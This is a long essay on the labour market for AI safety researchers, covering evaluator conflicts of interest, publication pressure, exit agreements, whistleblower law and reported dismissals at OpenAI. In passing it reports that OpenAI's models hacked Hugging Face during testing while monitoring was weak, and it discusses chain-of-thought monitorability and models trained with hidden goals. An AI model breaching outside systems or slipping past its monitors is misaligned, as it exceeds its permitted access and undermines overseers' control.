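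In the same month, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside the companies. The signatories ask that no frontier company own or govern an evaluation organisation or have other significant business with it. They also ask that evaluators control what they publish, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose and reduce other conflicts of interest.

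An evaluator who hopes to work for the company being evaluated has a conflict of interest that is hard to detect. Suppose an evaluator earning $200,000 thinks a harsh report would lower the chance of getting a $1.2 million job there next year from 20% to 10%. The report would then cost the evaluator an expected $100,000, half a year's pay, even though the company has offered nothing. The evaluator may have misjudged the company, which might prefer to hire its sharpest critic.

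Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reported in July 2026 that Google and Anthropic had also hired three economics professors to study AI's effect on jobs, and that some observers worried that corporate backing could influence their research.

Demand for evaluators is about to rise. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, and the companies that signed the White House Accord need outside auditors sooner. If five companies each require ten full-time technical auditors, they will need 50 people, equal to about 8% of the technical safety researchers McAleese found worldwide. Some of the work will go to accountants and security specialists, who could learn to check whether a company follows its written procedures, but judging the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities requires someone who could have designed it.

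Audit firms have time to train several groups of juniors before the first Illinois audits, but not to produce many people with ten years' experience. They will probably get their senior staff from METR, Apollo, AISI and the AI companies' own safety teams. Hiring from the companies would add to the number of independent evaluators, but hiring from METR would not, and it could leave METR with less time for research.

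### How much of the hiring is displacement

Outside organisations as a group do not seem to have shrunk while company safety teams grew. If company hiring had mostly moved people out of these organisations, they should have shrunk or left posts empty. AISI did not exist before November 2023, and its technical staff now outnumber the 85 full-time technical safety researchers whom McAleese counted at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in 2025. If outside organisations grew at all while the companies were adding safety posts, the total number of safety staff rose by more than the number of posts the companies added.

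However, the growth may have had little to do with the companies. Donors and governments paid for most of it, and outside organisations might have grown even faster if no company had hired from them. McAleese's growth curve can't settle this because it doesn't account for changes in each organisation's size.

Displacement probably depends heavily on seniority. MATS has 18 applicants for every place, so a nonprofit that loses a junior researcher can usually find another, and a company that hires a fellow who is new to safety adds someone to the field. Higher pay barely increases the number of senior researchers in the short run, so companies have to hire nearly all of them from other safety jobs or from capabilities research. The companies are therefore probably adding junior safety researchers while drawing senior ones away from the organisations that would train and check on them.

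Measuring this would require data on the previous jobs of the companies' safety recruits, turnover at the outside organisations, and how long those organisations take to fill a vacancy. An easier method, suggested in the discussion under Thomas-Walters' post, is to ask hiring managers, each time they fill a safety role, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if the successful candidate had not applied.

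## Promotion, publication and dissent inside the companies

AI companies can influence what their safety researchers study, publish and say in public. They do so mostly through ordinary management decisions, such as whom to promote and which papers to approve, and occasionally by dismissing someone.

### Which work earns credit

Suppose two safety researchers are up for promotion. One halved the rate at which a filter blocks harmless questions, and the product shipped on time with fewer complaints. The other spent the year testing whether a method for detecting deceptive models would work on more capable ones, and concluded that it probably wouldn't. The second result may matter more, but only the first shows a measurable improvement. A finding that a release should be delayed is even harder to reward, because it disrupts the plans of the colleagues whose praise would count towards promotion.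 Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of jobs with several tasks predicts that researchers in this position will shift towards measurable work like improving the filter.

Frontier companies do not appear to publish their criteria for promoting researchers, so the evidence comes from the research they release and from what staff say. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 by approach, and considered how much incentive a company had to pursue each one. Three areas had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives: the safety of many AI systems interacting, designs that would be safe from the outset, and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault so they can study it.

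The forecast for model organisms was too pessimistic. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and had several teams of researchers try to find it. Companies will evidently fund some research with no obvious commercial return, perhaps because their managers think it is important or because it impresses recruits.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from leading companies and universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while their attention to problems that appear once models are in use, such as bias, declined. There were also gaps in research on persuasive and addictive features. This roughly fits the companies' incentives, since testing helps them release a model and a paper on addictive features could reduce sales. But a count of papers leaves out work that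 companies don't publish. Andrea Vallone's team at OpenAI, for example, worked on users' emotional dependence on the company's models.

Staff accounts describe open conflict as well as drift. At OpenAI, Mira Murati frequently had to settle arguments between safety-first researchers and the commercial team, according to Fortune (2024). In October 2026, 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman about a more specific case. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that months before OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, two employees had warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), the executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

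OpenAI later replayed the incident with new monitors, which flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. The replay supports the two employees' warning, although OpenAI already knew about the breach when it ran the test. It isn't known whether the warning helped or hurt their careers, but anyone judging their work at the time by its effect on the schedule would have counted it against them.

### Who decides what gets published

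Safety researchers have a particular interest in publishing, because a paper lets outsiders check the result and gives the researchers a public record to show other employers. A company that restricts publication protects its secrets and also makes its staff harder for rivals to identify.

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and required more people to approve them. Some current and former researchers told the newspaper that the company had blocked a paper on vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT and was reluctant to release work that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws and said its policy was to tell the affected developer first.

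Daniel Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish, Fortune reported in 2024. Miles Brundage, the adviser who led AGI Readiness, left that October and said one reason was the difficulty of publishing on all the topics he cared about. The economist Tom Cunningham left in 2025. According to WIRED, he told colleagues that OpenAI's economic research team was under growing pressure to act as the company's advocate. He studied jobs, not safety, but the same managers have reason to treat unwelcome findings on either subject alike.

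All three had decided to leave, so they were probably more dissatisfied than their colleagues. Companies also have good reasons to withhold some papers, since a detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard would help an attacker. But outsiders never see the rejected papers. If a company's researchers produce 60 reassuring results and 40 worrying ones, and managers approve 90% of the first group and 50% of the second, the public sees 54 reassuring papers and 20 worrying ones. The share of worrying results falls from 40% of what the researchers found to 27% of what the company publishes. Researchers who expect a refusal may not start a project, and a count of rejections would not include those projects.

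A company could address suspicion that it suppresses unfavorable safety research by publishing how many safety papers its staff submitted for approval, how many it refused or delayed, and why. An outside reviewer would have to categorize the findings, since the company's managers could describe an embarrassing paper as a security risk.

When companies hire, though, competition for staff can favour researchers who have published on awkward subjects. Before Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni joined OpenAI, they and Jasmine Wang started a position paper on "chain-of-thought monitorability", the extent to which people can detect misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The paper urged the industry to preserve this monitorability, which faster or cheaper designs might reduce. OpenAI hired all three, presumably in part because of their public work on such subjects.

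### When AI systems run the experiments

The people MATS interviewed expected AI to reduce demand for junior staff, and a hypothetical team illustrates why. Two senior researchers can each properly check ten experiments a week, and eight juniors each run two, so the team produces 16 experiments a week and can check 20. If AI agents then let each junior run ten, the team produces 80 but can still check only 20. Two juniors would be enough to keep both seniors fully occupied, and the next hire ought to be a third senior.

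AI agents also change what junior researchers must do to earn promotion. Running experiments quickly and without errors used to be a good way to stand out, but agents are likely to take over this work first because tasks with a clear score are easy to automate. Researchers will still have to choose the question, notice when a result is too good to be true and decide what the results mean for a release, and managers have always found these skills hard to measure.

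A company that stops hiring junior researchers saves money immediately but has too few senior ones some years later. Rivals share part of that shortage, since a researcher trained at one company may well work for another by then. Each company therefore has a reason to leave training to others. Fellowships such as Anthropic's provide training despite this incentive, although Anthropic can recoup the expense by hiring some of its fellows.

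### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a release that barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested shares, and the company could also exclude them from the occasional sales where staff could sell shares.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI, left in April 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. He estimated that the shares he stood to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth, and The New York Times later valued them at roughly $1.7 million. His refusal left him free to say that he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI.

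Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, a few days after Leike's resignation. Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anybody's vested shares, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents containing such provisions, some with Altman's signature. By the end of the month OpenAI had told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, and had released them from their promise not to criticise the company unless the promise was mutual.

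OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is weak evidence that it did no harm, because the company has nobody to punish if nearly everyone signs and then keeps quiet. A researcher with $1.7 million at stake would also need to believe that speaking out would achieve a good deal, and most people who leave a job do not expect their opinion of it to change anything.

The publicity also affected Anthropic, a rival. In July 2024 one of its co-founders acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained similar clauses. He said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against people with safety concerns. The competing employers converged on a better practice, but only after a resignation, a refusal and a leak.

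### The "Right to Warn" and California's SB 53

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter with one current and one former employee of Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo was among them, and some of the others withheld their names. VentureBeat quotes their warning about dangers that ran from deeper inequality to a loss of control over AI "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report crimes, were of little use when most of these dangers were legal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

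- Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away earned pay because of it.
- They will offer an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They will let staff discuss such concerns publicly if they protect trade secrets.
- They will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

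The fourth principle would take the most control away from a company, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed. OpenAI responded that it welcomed debate and already had an anonymous hotline. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticised the signatories for accusing the company of recklessness without offering many details. The criticism is partly fair, but the letter's complaint was that confidentiality agreements prevent people from supplying such details.

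California wrote part of this into law with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier developers from retaliating against an employee who reports a violation of the act, or who reports company activities that they reasonably believe pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Once an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

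A company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief its officers and directors every quarter. These briefings might have helped the two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring, because their warnings would have reached people other than executives under pressure to ship.

The protection has narrow limits, as some hypothetical cases show.

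| Who reports a catastrophic danger | To whom | Does SB 53 protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Employee who tests models for dangerous capabilities | State attorney general or a federal authority | Yes |
| The same employee | Own manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Yes |
| The same employee | METR, a journalist or the public | No |
| Pretraining engineer | State attorney general | Probably not, because the act covers staff whose job is to deal with such risks |
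| Contractor who tests models | Anyone | No |

California's general whistleblower law may protect an engineer who reports illegal conduct by the company, but not one who reports conduct that is dangerous but legal. SB 53 also gives the public little information. Companies must report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state may keep the individual reports confidential. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

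### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR to examine the Hugging Face hack, and METR published a detailed report in late August 2026. On 12 September, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI, similar to that of employees. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal first reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

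All three had worked for other safety employers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic before going to OpenAI, where he co-authored its safety strategy and became METR's technical contact for the investigation. Wang had led a team at UK AISI and then helped run OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, tested models for misalignment at OpenAI and helped investigate the hack.

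OpenAI first said that Korbak, Wang and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 8 October the three published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, and gave short explanations on social media.

Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, orally but not in writing, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his answer, "Talking to METR was my job." The letter adds that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was still writing the rules while he worked on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

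According to Wang, OpenAI said it dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. She replied that the company had given her this access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, but it had not. She said the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

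Balesni had been trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable, which required him to talk to outsiders. According to the letter, he discussed the work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them. All three denied leaking material for a 1 September article in The Information about the technique behind OpenAI's Astra model. They argued that the article had damaged their efforts to limit designs that people can't monitor.

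OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and praised the researchers' "willingness to speak up and challenge ideas". The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not describe them or connect them to METR. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that Balesni believed the three had lost their jobs for putting safety above OpenAI's near-term corporate interests.

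Reports later in October described the investigation. Constantin writes that OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, used disappearing messages. The three researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. Many people use disappearing messages simply for privacy, but the setting also deletes the record, so neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use the deleted messages to prove whether the chats broke a rule.

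OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, at about the same time. Both sides agree that Korbak dealt with METR on the company's behalf, that Wang still had access to an executive's messages and opened one, and that Balesni shared some documents with people outside the company. They disagree about whether the company's rules allowed this conduct and whether OpenAI would have punished other employees for it if their work had been less inconvenient.

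Some evidence favours OpenAI. Wang coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowdown, and 394 OpenAI employees, or 5–9% of a workforce of somewhere between 4,500 and 8,000, signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. OpenAI is not known to have dismissed anyone for signing, though if it had wanted to silence critics, it would have had many others to dismiss. But OpenAI has given no public example of a rule that the three broke. Korbak and Wang also report quite different reasons for their dismissals, which would be odd if the company had acted on a single offence, but not if it had found several.

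In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. He had written a memo warning that the company needed better protection against espionage and, after a security incident, shared it with the board. According to *OpenAI #8*, Mowshowitz's summary of Aschenbrenner's account, the human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing it. Aschenbrenner said the leak was a safety planning document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments after removing what he thought was sensitive, and that colleagues did the same all the time. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal.

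In both cases, the employees said they had followed an accepted practice and the company said they had broken a rule. Both sides could be right if OpenAI tolerated the practice without changing the rule. An independent reviewer could find out by checking which rule each person broke, when OpenAI wrote it, and whether anyone else had done the same and kept their job.

The dismissals can make colleagues more cautious even if OpenAI's reasons were good. Suppose a researcher would lose $4 million in unvested shares if dismissed. If the researcher thinks a frank conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 1% risk of dismissal, the conversation has an expected cost of $40,000. If unclear rules raise the perceived risk to 5%, the expected cost is $200,000. The researcher will probably still hold conversations that a manager has approved in writing but skip informal ones, in which people tend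 to mention a problem before they are certain of it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A clear statement would lower the perceived risk without requiring the company to admit fault.

The evidence so far for a chilling effect is mainly what the dismissed researchers say about former colleagues. Wang warned those who remained that anyone raising concerns or working closely with outsiders "could be next, without being told why". A survey of OpenAI's safety staff would be better evidence, as would the number of internal reports they made before and after October.

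SB 53 would probably not have helped the three much. They seem to be the kind of employees it covers, but it does not protect disclosures to METR or Greenblatt. They would have to show that OpenAI dismissed them for telling a manager or a public authority about a violation or a catastrophic danger. In a letter dated 29 October, the House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information. They also asked OpenAI to answer 11 groups of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed others who talked to safety groups.

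The researchers had also feared that OpenAI might use their dismissal as a reason to stop working with METR, but that did not happen. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations that will evaluate OpenAI's work from inside. The programme has protocols for discussions with employees, which partly provide the clear rules that Korbak and colleagues wanted.

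The access is narrower than Altman's promise suggested. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot in which its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review one part of the company's alignment testing. Many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it did not meet the pledge of employee-level access, but credited OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible partners. An assessor with a fixed assignment depends more on staff being willing to mention problems that an assessor with an employee's access could come across unprompted.

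### Resignations in 2026

Several people resigned from OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026 and publicly explained why. The press often described them all as safety researchers, although one worked on capabilities and another mostly on economics.

| | Job | Safety work? | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, February | Led safeguards research at Anthropic | Yes | The difficulty of acting on one's values under pressure |
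| Zoë Hitzig, February | Researcher at OpenAI on how to build and price models | In part, on early safety policies | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon, September | Pretraining researcher at Anthropic, previously at OpenAI | No | A reckless race towards self-improving AI |

Sharma had worked on defences against the use of AI to make biological weapons and on models' tendency to flatter users. In his resignation letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, of which AI was one. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he did not accuse Anthropic of a specific breach. He planned to study poetry. Readers could take the letter as a warning about Anthropic or as an explanation of why he was changing careers, and it gave the company little to correct.

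Hitzig, an economist and poet, resigned as OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in an essay for The New York Times. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, assuming it had nothing to sell them. Hitzig did not think advertising was wrong in itself, but feared that a company dependent on it would come under pressure to manipulate users and weaken its own rules, as Facebook had. Hitzig proposed alternatives, including independent oversight with real power over how companies use such data. The complaint concerned a specific decision that OpenAI could have changed, but the company went ahead with the test.

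Coxon wrote that neither of his employers was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives" (Hopkins, 2026, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*). He had spent three years on pretraining, the work on which the two companies compete most directly. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) adds that he worried that people underestimate what AI can do. He left about ten weeks before Anthropic went public. He had joined earlier that year, so most of any share grant would not have vested.

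Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. His reply suggests that Anthropic's safety staff had considerable freedom to criticise the company while still working there. The contrast with OpenAI's dismissals is weaker than it looks, because Hubinger expressed an opinion, whereas OpenAI accused the researchers it dismissed of mishandling information.

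Coxon's post had 104 million views when Hopkins wrote about it a day later, a count of how often X displayed the post, not how many people read it. Hiscott and Hendrycks found that public attention to AI risk surged in the following days. The surge began with Coxon's post, but the post can't account for all of it. The Hugging Face hack and METR's report had already made the subject news, and the heads of frontier companies drew more attention to it by calling for a slowdown in the same period.

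An effect on company policy is harder to establish. Altman made his promise to outside evaluators four days after Coxon's post, but Mowshowitz describes it as a response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. The petition at OpenAI and the fear of regulation may also have contributed. Separating these influences would require knowing what the companies were planning before the post, which they have not published.

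The resignation with the largest audience came from someone who built models. Journalists and readers expect safety researchers to be worried, and may suspect them of wanting more money or influence for their own teams. A pretraining researcher who quits has no safety team to promote. Managers also find it harder to dismiss him as someone who doesn't understand the technology, and the company loses some of the skills its rivals are bidding for. But SB 53 protects only people whose job is to deal with catastrophic risk, so someone in Coxon's position who wanted to stay and report a danger would probably have had less legal cover than a colleague on the safety team.

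## Arguments for and against taking a safety job at a frontier company

People who have spent years on the question still disagree about whether a researcher who accepts a job at a frontier company would make AI safer. 80,000 Hours surveyed people with relevant expertise three times for *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, largely updated August 2024), and its recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks some jobs in safety research, policy and security are among the most useful anyone could do, but it expects the vast majority of jobs at these companies to mainly speed up the arrival of dangerous AI.

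In the 2025 post announcing his move to Anthropic, Carlsmith granted most of the objections. He thinks that AI has at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He joined because he thought it might be where he could help most, and said he would leave if he decided the move was a mistake.

### Access and skills

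The most practical argument for joining is that safety work goes better inside a frontier company. 80,000 Hours lists the advantages as stronger models, more computing power, better tools for experiments and stronger collaborators. Someone who writes safety procedures can also talk to the people who will have to follow them. Carlsmith had written a fairly abstract plan for solving alignment, and wanted to find out what carrying it out would take and what was missing from it.

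The value of access to a company's unreleased models depends on the project. A study that works on an open model gains little from it, and OpenAI's Superalignment team had access to the models but not enough chips. Some outside evaluators can now study unreleased models too. Confidentiality agreements can also stop a researcher from taking a discovery to their next employer. The argument for joining a company to gain access is strongest for someone whose research needs the newest model and who has asked the team's current members how much compute they actually receive.

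A frontier company is also a good place to learn, but the value of that learning depends on how much time is left to use it. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Biggest Lever*, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, estimates that it takes four or five years to make up for a year spent becoming 20% more productive. By the same arithmetic, someone who spends two years in a capabilities job, does no safety work there and comes out 20% more productive would need ten years to make up for the lost work. For anyone who expects the decisive period for AI to come sooner than that, training alone is a poor reason to take a capabilities job. A researcher in a safety job does useful work while learning and so has no lost work to make up for.

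Working at a frontier company can also make it harder to get some jobs later. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may hesitate to hire people who still have a financial stake in one.

### Influence on decisions

80,000 Hours has become more cautious about the idea that worried staff can steer a company. An earlier version of its advice, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, said "many roles" could do a lot to reduce risk, and listed the chance to shape the company's approach among the advantages. The current version says "some roles", omits that advantage, and advises readers not to make influence a big reason for joining.

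Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is one example of how safety staff at a frontier company can have influence on a large scale. The policy, published in 2023, tied the safeguards a model needs to the dangers it poses. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later wrote similar policies, apparently influenced by Anthropic's. But *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) points out that Anthropic has since removed its commitment to pause unilaterally under certain conditions. Staff who helped write the first policy may have changed the whole industry but lost the part of the policy they cared about most.

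*What should you do next?*, published by 80,000 Hours in 2026, tells staff at frontier companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon", and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained clarifications and commitments. The other two, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, are known for what they did after they left, so their examples are better evidence for having worked at OpenAI than for staying there.

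Opponents of joining reply that a safety team can be close to ceremonial, always too small to keep up with the people making models more powerful. Even then, a safety researcher could still be useful by seeing what the company is doing, warning the authorities if it becomes reckless, and arguing over lunch with capabilities researchers, who would otherwise mostly hear from one another. But the researcher has to be willing to speak up at the right moment, and one who always waits for a clearer sign of danger may never do it.

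Staff can also act together across companies. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research. The request probably carried more weight than it would have coming from outsiders.

### Should talent gather at the most careful company?

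If several companies are going to build very powerful AI anyway, it may be best for the most careful one to get there first. In that case, safety-minded people should join that company and help it lead, even in jobs unrelated to safety. 80,000 Hours accepts that boosting an unusually responsible company could reduce risk, if such a company exists.

Carlsmith believes Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be. When he imagines the industry without it, he feels worse about the future. He also accepts that Anthropic may already employ too much of the field's talent. The researchers there may start to think alike or hesitate to criticise the company, and many would be more useful if spread more widely. He responds that he can do his particular job, designing Claude's character, better at Anthropic than elsewhere, but beyond that he is "mostly just biting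 the bullet".

A researcher without such a specific reason has more cause to look elsewhere. In early 2026, one more person would have enlarged xAI's safety team by at least a third but would have barely changed the size of Anthropic's. However, a new hire at xAI might have had nobody to learn from and no say over releases.

In his letter, Zarkesh attacks the whole argument, which he used to accept. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He left in the summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the company's existence made the world better. In his account, Anthropic's staff are sincere, and that is part of the problem. If they believe that their company will do more good than its rivals, keeping it ahead looks like a duty, and they can justify almost any compromise on safety as necessary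 to do so.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and later came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He thinks the result was a faster race, because Anthropic advanced the technology itself and put pressure on OpenAI and Google. He adds that Chinese developers sped up by training their models on Claude's outputs.

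Zarkesh argues that the belief also discourages cooperation, because a company that justifies its speed by saying its rivals can't be trusted has a reason to keep distrusting them. Yet any agreement to slow down would need some trust, since even with outside evaluators there would be room for judgement calls. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes his warning that once a company has alienated its rivals, "it is difficult to lead them by example". He saw an opportunity for cooperation when OpenAI published its models' perplexity losses, a measure of how well they predict text, without any promise that competitors would do the same. He acknowledges that OpenAI may favour this measure because a limit based on it would suit OpenAI.

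The letter is good evidence of how some people at Anthropic reason, but weaker evidence that the company sped up the industry, which Zarkesh asserts without estimating by how much. After leaving, he had hundreds of conversations, including with staff at rival companies, and those people could have influenced him as his colleagues once did. He also gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for delaying its next training run and moving capabilities staff to safety, neither of which a company would have done if it could never accept the risk of falling behind.

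### Credibility, judgement and outside scrutiny

A respected safety researcher who joins a company may make it look more trustworthy than it is, because few of the customers, regulators and recruits who learn that the researcher works there also learn what the researcher thinks of the company. A careers adviser who recommends the company can have the same effect. Carlsmith tried to limit this effect by publishing his disagreements. He wrote that in a wiser world no company would be allowed to develop superintelligence with today's knowledge, and that he would probably push harder for regulation than Anthropic does. This helps people who read the post, but his presence on Anthropic's safety staff may still reassure those who don't.

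The job may also change what the researcher believes. Some people warned 80,000 Hours about this, although it thinks a complete reversal is unlikely. Carlsmith had published his main views before he joined and planned to stay in touch with people who disagreed with him, but he did not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, since they might be right. Because his earlier views are public, others can at least see how they change. A change that follows new experimental results would be less suspicious than one that happens to suit the company.

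Zarkesh reports that he did not fully notice his motivated reasoning until he left. Even while he questioned Anthropic's effect on the world, he found it deeply unsettling that work he was proud of might have done harm.

A job at Anthropic doesn't have to make people complacent about the danger of AI. After Jacob Coxon resigned, his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Nolan's report. Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But people who are honest about the danger may still be biased, and too quick to conclude that their own company should keep building because the others are worse. Coxon described Anthropic in similar terms, as a place where people understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first".

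Owning shares also gives employees a financial reason to want the share price to rise. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he could afford to leave or to see Anthropic's shares fall. A commenter on his post had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their shares to charity, the most their employer would match. Such a pledge reduces the employee's personal gain from a higher share price, but an employee who cares about the charities will still want the price to rise.

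Working at a company can also limit what a researcher says in public. Before accepting the job, Carlsmith agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there. He may publish on anything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informed. A well-known writer can probably negotiate such terms more easily than a new graduate. The terms also don't remove informal pressure or lack of time, both of which Carlsmith acknowledges.

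Outside scrutiny is weaker if the people best able to judge the companies all work for them. Benton moved from Anthropic's safety team to METR for a similar reason. He doubts that governments will find the will to restrain AI development while nobody outside the companies can see what is happening at the frontier. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing.

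Some people argue that safety-minded researchers should work only on restraining the companies, and that this is easier from outside. Carlsmith answers that a pause in AI development would mostly buy time for safety research, so somebody has to do the research. He adds that company staff can also help with restraint, for instance by sharing credible evidence of danger. But the public may not believe such evidence if it comes only from company employees.

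### The case of human feedback

Safety researchers may also speed up the technology they worry about. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at OpenAI developed much of it for safety reasons, and it later became central to chatbots.

Paul Christiano was one of the main people behind reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that he wanted to start with artificial feedback in 2017, but his manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him to use human judges from the start. Geoffrey Irving then built a team to apply the method to language models, which finished its first project in 2019. Christiano took over the team and improved the results until they seemed ready for products. When he left at the beginning of 2021, Jan Leike succeeded him.

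Christiano always expected RLHF to have problems once people could no longer judge a system's work, and he wanted to study remedies, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in problems that would come later. He concluded that somebody had to make the simple method work first. This would also teach safety researchers how to turn theory into working systems.

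The objection is that RLHF made AI more useful and therefore more profitable, which brought in money for more powerful models. Christiano gave several answers:

- RLHF mattered little to revenue in early 2023, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well.
- Others would have developed it anyway once it became valuable.
- Holding back a useful technique leads people to underestimate AI for longer, and progress is then more abrupt when they catch up.

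In a footnote he added much later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent over four years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that RLHF was roughly the only thing that separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that someone was going to close that gap within months.

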